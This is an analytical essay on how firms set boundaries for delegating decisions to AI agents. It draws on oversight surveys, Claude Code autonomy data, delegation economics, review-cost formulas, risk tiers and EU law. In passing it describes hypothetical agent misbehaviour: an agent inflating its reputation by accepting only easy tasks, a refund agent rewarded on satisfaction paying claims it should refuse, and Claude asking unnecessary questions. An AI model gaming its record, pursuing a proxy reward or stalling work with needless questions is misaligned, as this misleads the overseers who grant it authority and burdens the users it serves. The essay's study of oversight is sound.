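Between April and June 2026, IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 senior executives responsible for AI. According to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions*, 73% say their organisation has identified decisions that require human oversight, and 61% say AI decision rights are clear and consistently applied. So at least 12% of these organisations have identified where they need human oversight but lack clear, consistently applied rules for it.

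In the same survey, 48% said that agents can start and complete tasks spanning workflows. This figure is unrelated to the 48% of operational decisions that chief executives surveyed by IBM expect AI to make by 2030. It also looks far too high next to TCS's finding that just 9% of executives reported agents capable of securely orchestrating workflows across enterprise applications. TCS set a harder test, because agents had to be secure and work across applications. IBM's respondents run their firms' AI programmes, so they know the agents better and perhaps have more reason to report success.

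Three-quarters of IBM's respondents said that governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action. A delay could come from a badly designed approval queue or from a review that stopped a harmful payment, so this result doesn't show that firms have too many controls.

Even clear rules can fail in daily work. Help Net Security reports that in the Ivanti survey, 85% of IT professionals said every agent and workflow in their IT organisation has a named, accountable owner, but only 42% said this accountability holds up in practice. Among Avanade's respondents whose companies deployed or scaled AI quickly, 25% reported a loss of visibility, control or agent permissions. A firm in that position may be granting agents more autonomy than its managers know, and therefore understating that autonomy in surveys.

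### The fall from 75% to 56%

The technology news site VentureBeat repeats some of its survey questions, so its results can suggest a direction of change. For one question, respondents say whether their firm lets AI agents make some production changes (changes to the software or systems that customers and staff are using) without human review if the changes pass automated tests. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the share who already allow this or are building towards it within a year fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August.

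Both percentages exclude firms that do not deploy autonomous agents. VentureBeat had 140 respondents in August, and about 118 remain after excluding the 16% at such firms. Of these, 32% already allowed some changes without review, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes, and another 24% were building towards it. The share who expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%. The first two groups make up the 56% described as firms that "trust" agents to change live systems, which is a generous description because nearly half of them do not yet allow unreviewed changes.

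The change in the proportion of senior respondents does not explain the fall. Final decision-makers on AI purchases made up 44% of the July sample and 53% of the August sample. In July they were more likely than others to favour unreviewed changes, so the higher proportion of them in August should have raised the result. Among these decision-makers, the share favouring unreviewed changes fell from 88% to 61%.

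The samples may still differ in other ways. VentureBeat drew separate groups of readers and panel members who chose to take part, so it did not survey the same firms twice. Use of OpenAI's evaluation tools also nearly doubled between the two surveys, from 31% to 59%. Firms rarely adopt software that fast, so the jump makes it more likely that August's respondents came from a different mix of companies.

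VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (23 July 2026) gives a lower figure, two-thirds, for 157 enterprises. If the two-thirds figure counts all respondents, and about one in nine had no autonomous agents, it would be the same result as the 75%. If it comes from an earlier survey of firms that deploy agents, the share rose before it fell, and the August result looks more like ordinary variation.

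Respondents had some reason for caution. In August, 61% of those whose firms test AI before release said that, within the past year, an agent or AI feature had passed those tests and then caused a failure that reached customers. But Plumb acknowledges that VentureBeat's data does not show why the share fell. The essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of the most advanced AI cannot have caused the fall, because it was published on 12 September, after the survey. A third survey with the same firms would be more useful than further guesses about the cause.

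### What Claude Code users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from Claude Code, which writes and runs software on a user's behalf, rather than users' own estimates of how they use it. By default, the agent asks for permission before each action. Users can switch to full auto-approval, which lets it work through a session without asking.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full auto-approval in about 20% of them. By around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

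People who trust the agent more also stop it more. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she turns off approval requests, she moves from being in the loop to being on the loop, and has to stop the agent while it is working. Her interruptions partly replace the refusals she used to make.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that users interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they don't, and that every session has the same number of turns. They would interrupt 5% of turns overall if a fifth of sessions were on auto-approval (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21%), and 9% if two-fifths were. The switch to auto-approval could therefore explain the entire increase, but only if users on auto-approval interrupt about a fifth of their turns. If the real difference is smaller, experienced users must also be stepping in more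 for some other reason. Anthropic suggests that they have better instincts for when the agent needs help.

Anthropic takes the higher interruption rate as a sign that experienced users are still supervising. That seems reasonable, but the rate does not measure what share of errors they catch. A user who stops 9 turns in 100 may have caught every serious error or missed most of them. Experienced users are also a selected group. The data covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the February study averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent may have given up long before that.

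The agent also limits its own autonomy by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Anthropic trains its models to do this but concedes that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments. A firm's own agents limit their autonomy in a similar way when they escalate to a person.

### The "deployment overhang"

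Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". Part of its evidence is how long Claude Code works before stopping. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and has hardly changed, but the longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was smooth, whereas better models alone should have caused a jump at each release. Anthropic therefore infers that users were also making fuller use of abilities the models already had.

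Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These staff build the product, however, so they may be better than most customers at judging when to intervene.

The comparison with METR's time horizons is weaker. Anthropic cites METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, whereas even the longest Claude Code turns lasted about 42 minutes. But METR's figure is the time a person would need, and an agent may do the same work much faster. METR also tests models where mistakes have no real consequences. Anthropic acknowledges that the two measures are not directly comparable, so the difference between them does not measure the overhang.

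The overhang probably exists for some programming tasks, but that doesn't mean firms should close it. A firm may want to approve payments that an agent would get right 99 times in 100, if the one error could send €80,000 to a fraudster. Anthropic also earns money when customers use its agents more. And although the longest turns had been getting longer, they became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic says this may be because its number of users grew rapidly, and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

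### Beyond one coding agent

Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls from agents that other companies had built on its models. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending an email. A person appeared to be in the loop in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions, which could include emailing a customer the wrong price.

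People had some part in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% on the most complex. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, and that experienced users may be doing more of the complex work. Whatever the cause, firms cannot assume that their people check agents most closely on the hardest tasks.

These percentages depend on Claude's own classifications, which Anthropic could only partly check because of privacy limits. Claude saw each tool call in isolation, so it may have missed a person who reviewed the work later, and some apparently risky actions were probably tests. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls, and no other field Anthropic lists accounted for more than a few percent. The Decoder's headline, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere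 else*, still goes too far, because about half the calls came from outside software. Programmers can usually test a change and undo it, so their readiness to auto-approve is weak evidence of how a bank should treat loan decisions.

Claude Code's users are also not the same as firms. A programmer can turn on auto-approval without her employer having decided anything, and some users are working on their own projects.

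Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It doesn't update the auto-approval and interruption rates. People made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to build and when it is finished, but only 20% of execution decisions, such as which files to change. At those rates, in a session with 10 planning decisions and 40 execution decisions, Claude would make 35 of the 50, or 70%, although the user had mostly decided what to do. A firm that measures its agents' autonomy by counting decisions would have to count the two kinds separately.

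Agents also did more work per instruction for users who knew their subject well, taking about 12 actions per prompt from an expert and about five from a novice. An expert here is someone who knows the task well but may never have written a program, such as an accountant who knows exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce. Novices' sessions reached verified success, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users of intermediate skill or above. Longer unsupervised runs therefore went with better results, but mostly for people who could tell the agent precisely what they wanted.

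Anthropic's June study and the auto-approval and interruption rates from February cover only interactive sessions, in which a person exchanges messages with the agent. Anthropic says non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. Claude Code probably has the most autonomy in those sessions, because nobody may be present to approve or interrupt its actions.

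## Setting the delegation boundary from business strategy

A firm can set the delegation boundary by asking, for each decision, how much a wrong answer would cost and whether customers choose the firm partly for how its people decide. Two firms can sensibly set different boundaries for the same decision. Economists who study delegation warn that a manager can keep the right to decide and still lose control of the decision. After dividing up its decisions, the firm can use a short formula to identify which individual cases a person should review. The formula works for isolated errors, so the firm also needs to limit the total an agent can lose.

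The procedure draws on economics and on recent proposals for AI agents. It is a sensible order of work more than a tested method.

### From strategy to a list of decisions

The firm starts by writing down what it competes on and which losses it will not accept. Both statements should be specific enough to decide real cases. For example, "We are the cheapest in town, and we never argue about anything under $20" helps staff decide whether to refund a toaster returned after six weeks, which "We put customers first" does not. The unacceptable losses might include sending customers' card details to a stranger, or paying out $10,000 in wrong refunds from a single fault. The firm either leaves the decisions that could cause these losses to people or limits the agent so that the losses cannot happen. It should do this before looking at savings, because a large enough saving per case can make almost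 any risk look acceptable on average.

Next, the firm lists the decisions it might delegate, rather than whole jobs. A refund clerk decides whether a parcel arrived, whether the claim is in time, whether the customer broke the product, whether to make an exception, and whether to bar someone who claims every week. An agent might be better than the clerk at the first two and very bad at the last two. If the firm delegates "refunds" as a single job, it has to give the agent the same autonomy over all five. It may also lose decisions that nobody wrote down, such as when to warn the buying department that customers keep returning the same model of kettle.

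*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, suggests "contract-first decomposition" for deciding how finely to divide the work. A firm delegates a task only if someone can check the result precisely, and otherwise keeps splitting the task until someone can check each piece that way. The courier's record shows whether the parcel arrived, and a photograph may show whether the customer broke the product. But "should we make an exception for her?" has no checkable answer however finely the firm splits the task, so that decision stays with a person.

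Some short, predictable tasks are too small to delegate, because specifying, monitoring and checking an agent's work can cost more than the work is worth. Tomašev and colleagues call this limit a "complexity floor". For example, a fixed rule in the shop's software can refund a lost $6 phone case without an agent. A retailer can ignore much of their framework because it concerns markets in which agents bid for work from other agents. They also offer no experiments to show that firms using the framework do better.

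### Rating and assigning each decision

The firm then rates each decision on six points.

| Rating | Favours the agent | Favours a person |
|---|---|---|
| Size of loss | A wrong answer costs little | One wrong answer could do serious damage |
| Reversibility | The firm can undo it cheaply | Nobody can undo it |
| Frequency | Thousands of similar cases a day | A few cases a year |
| Speed needed | A delay of minutes costs money | A day's wait costs almost nothing |
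| Written rules | Rules settle nearly every case | Two experienced people would often disagree |
| Distinctive judgement | Customers don't care who decides | Customers choose the firm partly for how it decides |

Adding up the ratings would be a mistake, because the risk of a large, irreversible loss should keep a decision with a person even if the other four ratings favour the agent. Frequency also counts both for and against delegation, since an agent that handles thousands of cases saves more money but can repeat the same mistake thousands of times.

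Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task, several of which match the table. Their "criticality" covers the size of the loss, and they rate reversibility separately. "Subjectivity" is how much success depends on preference, and high subjectivity makes rules hard to write. The list omits frequency and whether the judgement sets the firm apart. The second omission matters for strategy because a decision can be easy to automate and still be the reason customers come back.

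A firm can sometimes change a task's rating by changing the task. Sending an email to a customer is irreversible, so a firm can have the agent only draft it. A retailer that holds each refund for 24 hours before paying can cancel a wrong one, but every customer then waits longer for the money.

Finally, the firm assigns each decision to the agent, a person or both. For shared decisions, it also needs to specify who does what. The agent might prepare the file for a person to decide, or decide ordinary cases and escalate the rest. It might also be allowed to approve claims but not deny them, so that a person reviews every claim before the firm denies it. The law rules out some of these options, whatever the firm's strategy.

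### Two retailers and the same refund

A customer writes to a shop six weeks after buying a bag to say the clasp has broken. The shop accepts returns for 30 days, and the law in this example lets it refuse.

At a low-cost retailer, the bag is a suitcase that cost $80, and the request is one of 3,000 that day. The retailer competes on price, and its staff cost $60 an hour, so an extra minute of staff time on each request would cost $3,000 a day. Its agent applies the 30-day rule, refuses politely and tells the customer how to appeal. A wrong refusal usually costs the retailer little more than the appeal. People handle appeals, suspected fraud and larger sums.

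At a luxury retailer, the bag is a $3,000 handbag, and the shop gets 40 requests a day. Its customers pay partly for the service. If the woman with the broken clasp buys a bag every year, correctly refusing her under the 30-day rule could lose the shop $3,000 a year in sales for as long as she would have remained a customer. The sales adviser who knows her might offer a free repair and lend her another bag for Saturday's wedding. So the agent collects the purchase and repair records, and the adviser decides. The agent could still approve the return of an unworn bag within 30 days, since the customer gets what she asked for.

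| | Low-cost retailer | Luxury retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Competes on | Price | Service |
| Typical refund | $80 | $3,000 |
| Requests a day | 3,000 | 40 |
| The agent alone | Pays or refuses whatever the rules settle, up to a limit | Approves returns that are clearly within the rules |
| A person | Decides appeals, suspected fraud and larger sums | Decides every refusal and every exception |
| Cost of 20 minutes of staff time per request | $60,000 a day | $800 a day |

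The retailers have the same return policy, and their agents could run on the same model. But they differ in the size of the loss, the number of cases and what their customers pay for. Mistakes are also harder to reverse at the luxury retailer, because a customer who feels insulted may leave without appealing.

The luxury retailer could be wrong about its customers. Some may prefer an instant answer over a conversation with an adviser, and the retailer can find out by offering both. A firm's view of what it competes on is partly a guess, so the delegation boundary based on that view is too.

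### The right to decide and control of the decision

Reserving a decision for a person does not guarantee that she controls it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a manager and a subordinate can each put effort into learning which of several projects is best. If the manager learns enough, she chooses the project she prefers. If she doesn't, a blind choice could be disastrous and the subordinate's proposal is probably acceptable, so she approves whatever he proposes, which gives him real authority.

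Suppose that the manager's favourite project is worth B to her, and the subordinate's favourite is worth αB, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely their interests agree. The manager becomes informed with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. Leaving aside the cost of her own effort, she can expect:

- EB + (1 − E)eαB if she keeps the right to decide
- eαB + (1 − e)EB if she gives it to the subordinate

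For the same levels of effort, the difference is eE(1 − α)B, so the right to decide matters only when both have studied the case and want different things.

If one manager at the low-cost retailer had to approve all 3,000 refunds in an eight-hour day, she would have under ten seconds for each. Her E would be close to zero, and so would the value of her formal authority. Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency make such rubber-stamping more likely. Requiring her approval would also be unfair to her. Tomašev and colleagues warn against a "moral crumple zone", an arrangement that gives a person no meaningful control and includes her mainly to take the blame.

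In Aghion and Tirole's model, a manager should be more willing to delegate decisions that matter little to her, that matter a lot to the subordinate, or on which she can trust him. She should keep decisions she knows well from experience, which they call "core competencies", because she already has most of the information and gains little from the subordinate's research. The usual strategic argument for keeping core competencies is instead that they set the firm apart.

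Some of this reasoning does not apply to software. A human subordinate works harder to find good projects when nobody can overrule him, and he may accept lower pay in return for more say. An AI agent needs neither incentive, so the case for delegating to it has to rest on its cost, speed and accuracy, and on how well its goal matches the firm's. If developers reward a refund agent for customer satisfaction scores, for example, it may pay claims that the retailer would rather refuse.

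The model also includes a middle course, "contingent delegation", in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the manager reviews the result afterwards. The manager reverses the decision only if the loss exceeds the cost of reversing it. This would suit refunds in store credit, which the retailer can cancel, better than cash refunds that have already reached a customer's bank account.

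### How a better AI can reduce human effort

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to a firm with both an employee and an AI. The AI finds the firm's best option with probability E, without effort. The employee has to work to learn anything, and she works less (falls "asleep at the wheel") when she expects the AI to make the decision.

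The employee's effort depends on who has the final say. Let β be the value to her of the firm's favourite option, as a fraction of the value to her of her own favourite. With a simple quadratic cost of effort, the probability that she finds out what she needs to know is 1 − βE if she decides and 1 − E if the AI decides. In the following example, the best option is worth $100 to the firm, the employee's favourite is worth $90 to the firm, and β is 0.5.

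| AI finds the best option | If the employee decides | If the AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| Never (no AI) | Effort 100%, value to the firm $90 | Not applicable |
| 50% of the time | Effort 75%, value $80 | Effort 50%, value $72.50 |
| 90% of the time | Effort 55%, value $90 | Effort 10%, value $90.90 |

An AI that is right half the time makes this firm worse off, whoever decides, because the employee's effort falls by more than the AI makes up for. The firm loses less if she has the final say. Only when the AI is nearly as good as she is does it make sense to let the AI decide. (For one type of effort cost, the working paper derives a condition in which the ratio of the two effort levels is upside down. The figures in the table come directly from its payoff equations.)

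Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm might deliberately use an AI that is less reliable, or biased against an employee's preferences, to keep the employee making an effort. Miller (2020), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes how this could work in hiring. Managers who favour people like themselves might read every application more carefully if an unbiased AI kept recommending someone else. But if those managers still make the final decision, they can use the extra effort to argue for the candidates they already wanted.

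The example exaggerates the problem. It assumes that the employee makes a full effort without AI and that the firm saves nothing on wages by using it. It also assumes that the AI always chooses what is best for the firm when it knows the answer. The results come from a model, not from data on real firms, and they are a poor reason to make an agent worse on purpose.

If β is 1, so that the employee is just as happy with the firm's choice as with her own, her effort is 1 − E whether or not she has the final say. A refund clerk who doesn't mind which suitcases the retailer pays for is close to this case, so giving her the final say won't make her examine refund requests more carefully. The luxury shop's sales adviser cares about keeping her own customers, so having the final say gives her more reason to study the case. Firms should expect giving someone the final say to increase effort more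 when that person has a stake in the outcome.

### When a review pays

The low-cost retailer still has to decide which of its 3,000 daily refund cases a clerk should check before the agent's decision takes effect. Let p be the agent's error rate, q the clerk's catch rate, L the loss from an error and c the cost of one review. Without a review, the retailer expects to lose p × L on each case. With one, it pays c and still loses p × (1 − q) × L on the errors that the clerk misses. The review therefore pays when

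p × q × L > c

Suppose the agent makes an error in 2% of cases and the clerk catches 60% of them. She spends four minutes on each case and costs $60 an hour, so a review costs $4. The review pays for itself only if the loss per error exceeds $4 ÷ (0.02 × 0.6), or about $333. If she catches only 20% of errors, the threshold rises to $1,000.

| Error rate | Catch rate | A review pays if an error costs more than |
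|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | $333 |
| 2% | 20% | $1,000 |
| 1% | 60% | $667 |
| 10% | 60% | $67 |

Reviewing all 3,000 daily cases would take 200 hours and cost $12,000. The agent's 60 daily errors cost $80 each, or $4,800 in total, and the clerks would prevent $2,880 of that. If the retailer reviews only the 120 cases in which an error would cost more than $333, it spends $480 a day.

The retailer should also look for cases where the agent is more likely to make mistakes, as the last row of the table shows. If the agent's error rate is 10% on claims about damaged goods, even an $80 refund is worth checking, but a single dollar limit would let all of these refunds through unchecked.

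A better agent raises the threshold. If the error rate halves to 1%, the threshold doubles to $667. Athey and colleagues' model suggests that the clerk will also pay less attention, and if her catch rate halves to 30%, the threshold doubles again to about $1,333. Firms should measure how many errors their reviewers catch rather than assume 60%.

The retailer can use the formula without knowing p and q separately. It needs only their product, which is the share of reviewed cases in which the clerk finds and corrects an error. She can record this share, which here is 1.2%. The clerk will also overturn some correct decisions. If she does this in 1% of the correct cases, and each mistake costs $80, a review costs an extra 78 cents on average and the threshold rises from $333 to about $399.

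L is harder to estimate because it is not always the refund amount. Wrongly refunding a suitcase that comes back in good condition costs less than $80, while wrongly refusing a loyal customer may cost far more. For the luxury retailer, with an L of $3,000 and the same error and catch rates, a review is worth $36. That exceeds the $20 cost of its adviser's 20 minutes, even before counting any goodwill.

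### A fault that repeats

The formula treats each case as separate, but an agent can repeat the same mistake all day. Suppose a software update causes the refund agent to wrongly pay $80 in 5% of cases. That is 150 payments a day, or $12,000, which exceeds the retailer's $10,000 limit for a single fault.

The formula leaves out the main benefit of reviewing these cases, which is that once the clerk has found one of the wrong payments, the retailer can stop all the others. Without that benefit, the cases would still not be worth reviewing, because with p at 5%, q at 60% and L at $80, a review is worth $2.40 and costs $4.

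For this purpose, it can check a random sample, in which each case has a 3% chance (5% × 60%) of exposing the fault. A clerk who checks 100 cases a day, at a cost of $400, has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the wrong payments. But this assumes that the checks are independent. If the wrong payments all look correct on her screen, she may miss every one. Someone also has to notice that several of the errors she finds have the same cause.

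The retailer therefore also needs a cap on the total the agent pays out in a period. Tomašev and colleagues propose "graduated authority", in which less trusted agents face strict limits on the value of each transaction, but such a limit would not stop 150 separate payments of $80.

A single cap on all refunds may be too loose. If the agent normally pays $192,000 a day and the fault raises this to $204,000, a daily cap of $210,000 would never take effect. It would protect the retailer only against a bigger fault, such as paying every customer twice. Caps on particular types of claim can be much tighter. Suppose the wrong payments all go to customers who say their parcel never arrived, and the agent normally pays $3,000 a day for these claims. A daily cap of $5,000 on this type would stop the agent a third of the way through the day, after about 50 wrong payments and a loss of $4,000.

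An agent can earn a higher limit with a good record, but the record has to cover similar cases. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. A year of correct $20 refunds is weak evidence that it can handle $900 refunds.

### What risk tiers add

A firm with hundreds of agents may want a quicker way to sort them than rating every decision. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, by Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) of the Responsible AI Institute, scores each agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including its authority to act, the sensitivity of its data, how many people it could harm and whether anyone can undo its actions. An agent that scores 3 on any dimension or is fully autonomous goes in Tier 3, the highest. One that scores 1 on every dimension goes in Tier 1, and the rest go in Tier 2.

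The controls increase with each tier. Tier 1 agents need documentation, audit logs and basic human oversight. Tier 2 adds limits on the agent's behaviour, closer monitoring and a way to shut it down. Tier 3 agents may also need outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators and board approval.

The rule that a single 3 puts an agent in the top tier follows the same reasoning as the firm's list of unacceptable losses, since good scores elsewhere can't cancel out one serious danger. But the rule puts many agents in that tier. Of the seven typical agents that Liu and colleagues score, four are in Tier 3, three are in Tier 2 and none is in Tier 1. One of the Tier 3 agents only advises people, who make every decision. Its average score is 1.42, but it handles regulated data.

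Liu and colleagues' scores for transaction agents, the type closest to a refund agent, seem inconsistent with their own rubric. They describe these agents as carrying out purchases and payments, yet give them 1 for authority to act, the score for agents that only read or advise. The rubric gives 3 for full authority to execute transactions, which would move these agents from Tier 2 to Tier 3. Customer-service agents that resolve tickets independently are already in Tier 3, and a refund agent that sends money itself probably belongs there too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective, so a firm might ask two people to score each agent separately and discuss the differences.

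The tiers are little help in drawing the delegation boundary. None of the dimensions measures the sum at stake, so a refund agent with a $20 limit could get the same scores as one with a $2,000 limit. The tiers also describe an agent as a whole, whereas the boundary separates the decisions it may make from those it may not. They are most useful for choosing the controls an agent needs once the firm has decided what it may do.

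### Adding agents or redesigning the process

So far the low-cost retailer has taken its refund process as given. Suppose a clerk reads each request, a supervisor approves refunds over $50, and the finance department pays once a week. If an agent takes over only the clerk's reading, the customer still waits for any required approval and then for the weekly payment. Deloitte calls adding an agent to an existing process in this way "layering".

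A redesign starts with three questions that Deloitte suggests: who should do the work, which steps the firm can eliminate, and how the order should change. If the courier's record shows that a parcel is lost, the retailer could refund the customer before she writes. If 600 of the 3,000 daily requests concern such parcels, a fixed rule could handle them all without a decision from an agent or a clerk. The retailer could also drop the supervisor's $50 limit, because her review costs more than it saves for amounts of $333 or less.

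Redesign takes longer to pay back than layering. In a hypothetical case, layering costs the retailer $200,000 and saves $1,000 a day from the start, while a redesign costs $1.5 million, takes a year to build and then saves $4,000 a day. The retailer recovers the cost of layering in 200 days and the cost of the redesign in just over two years. After three years, the redesign has a net gain of about $1.4 million, compared with $0.9 million for layering. A manager with an annual budget might still choose layering because the redesign saves nothing in its first year.

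Most firms seem to be layering agents onto existing processes. Most of the 20 executives and specialists Deloitte interviewed said that their organisations were doing this. In HFS Research's survey, 37% were layering agents onto existing workflows, 32% were making limited improvements, and only one in five were redesigning workflows for autonomy. Haste may be part of the reason. In their 2025 survey, Ransbotham and colleagues found that 35% of organisations had adopted agents within two years and another 44% planned to do so soon. They conclude that agents are spreading faster than leaders can redesign processes or assign decision rights.

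Firms may think they are doing more than this. In Deloitte's survey, 65% said their organisation was transforming people, processes and technology together. Yet only 21% rated their business processes as prepared or highly prepared for agents, the lowest share for any of the seven areas in the survey. Most of the 65% have probably not got very far with their processes.

Readiness was higher, at 46%, among organisations that had scaled up their use of agents. If these are the 15% that report scaled adoption across functions, the figure comes from only about 75 of the 501 respondents. The figure also doesn't show that redesign leads to success, because organisations with well-organised processes may have found it easier to scale up.

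Respondents expect redesign to come later. Deloitte found that 31% expect to redesign the majority of their processes within two years, and 74% expect to redesign or rebuild nearly half within four. These figures are not directly comparable, because "nearly half" is a lower bar than "the majority". The survey does not compare the returns of firms that layered AI onto existing processes with those of firms that redesigned them.

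The obstacles that its respondents named give firms good reason not to rush. They include poorly documented and poorly understood processes, fragmented data and systems, and entrenched ways of working, according to CIO Dive. Perhaps the retailer began requiring a supervisor's approval because a clerk had refunded his friends, even if the step may now look outdated. An agent wouldn't have that motive, but a fraudster might trick it into paying, so the retailer should find out what the step prevents before removing it.

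Deloitte recommends layering as "a bridge, not the destination", and the review formula gives a reason to agree. A retailer needs a rough estimate of the agent's error rate to choose a sensible limit, and it can get one by running a layered agent while the clerks are still there. If the rate turns out to be 6% instead of 2%, errors on $80 refunds cost $14,400 a day instead of $4,800. A retailer that has kept its clerks can hand the difficult cases back to them the same afternoon, but one that has rebuilt the process without them may have to hire and train staff first.

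## Decisions the law keeps for people

The law stops firms from handing some decisions to AI agents. Most of these decisions affect individuals, such as whether someone gets a loan, keeps a job or receives medical treatment. In California, only a clinician may refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of certain systems, but usually not human approval of each result.

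### Decisions with nobody involved

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to decisions that AI agents make about people. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's introductory text gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention". Refusing to refund an $80 suitcase would rarely be significant enough, at least if the customer has no legal right to the money.

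Article 22 works as a prohibition, although it reads like a right that people have to claim. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA ruling, which held that a firm can break the rule even if the person affected never invokes it. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

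So an agent may make some significant decisions alone if one of the exceptions applies and a person is available afterwards. A firm without an exception has to involve a person before the decision takes effect, but Article 22 doesn't specify how much that person has to do. The European Commission proposed rewording the article in November 2025, so firms should check the current text.

### A credit score that was itself a decision

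The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit information agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. It told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its business partners, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The CJEU held that Article 22 still applied to SCHUFA. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the applicant's score was poor. Because the score played a "determining role", the CJEU treated calculating it as an automated decision in itself. Otherwise a credit agency could avoid Article 22 by calling its score a preparatory step. The applicant might also be unable to get an explanation from anyone, since the agency would not owe her one and the bank generally wouldn't know how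 the score was calculated.

Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the ruling to mean that human involvement at the banks made no difference, because staff almost always followed the scores. That goes slightly further than the judgment, which classified SCHUFA's score as an automated decision but didn't settle whether a bank's own refusal was one too.

The ruling is still a problem for any firm that relies on a nominal approver, someone who signs whatever the agent recommends. Suppose a bank's own agent scores loan applicants, and a loan officer confirms 99 of every 100 refusals it proposes without opening the files. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she has formal but not real authority over the loans. By analogy with SCHUFA, the agent's score could already count as the decision, in which case her signature would not take it outside Article 22. The analogy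 is imperfect because this bank has both the score and the information needed to explain it, so the applicant knows whom to ask. But if a signature were enough, any firm could avoid the rule by hiring someone to sign.

A careful officer will agree with an accurate agent most of the time, so a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that her approval is nominal. The CJEU gave no percentage above which reliance becomes too strong. As Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, points out, the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders used the score. A bank would therefore want other evidence that its officer really decides. It could show that she sees the applicant's file as well as the score, has time to read it, and can approve a loan against the agent's advice without asking anyone.

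### What the AI Act will require of overseers

The AI Act imposes oversight duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment, according to National Law Review. Article 14 applies mainly to providers, the firms that develop these systems or sell them under their own names. Article 26 applies to deployers, the firms that use them. A firm that builds its own screening agent and puts it into service under its own name is both a provider and a deployer.

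The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as of 27 July 2026. A provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
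- intervene in its operation, or stop it safely

A person can do all of this without approving every result, so human-on-the-loop oversight could be enough for many high-risk systems, as long as the person can see and reverse individual results. The requirement is much stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

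Article 14 imposes a modest duty on automation bias. The provider must make it possible for overseers to stay aware of the bias, but the article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe the division of responsibility between providers and deployers as asymmetric. The provider can explain automation bias in its instructions and design a screen that shows the evidence before the score, but the deployer decides whether an overseer gets ten seconds or ten minutes for each case.

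Deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. A clerk who needs her manager's permission to override the agent probably lacks that authority. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that many teams assume an organisational chart proves they have human oversight. A training record, written authority to override the agent and a log of the cases the overseer changed would be more convincing.

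Under Article 26, the deployer must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. A deployer with reason to think the system presents a risk, as the Act defines it, must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on those workers. For many high-risk systems, the deployer must also tell people that the system makes, or helps make, decisions about them. The duty to inform applies even if a person reviews every case.

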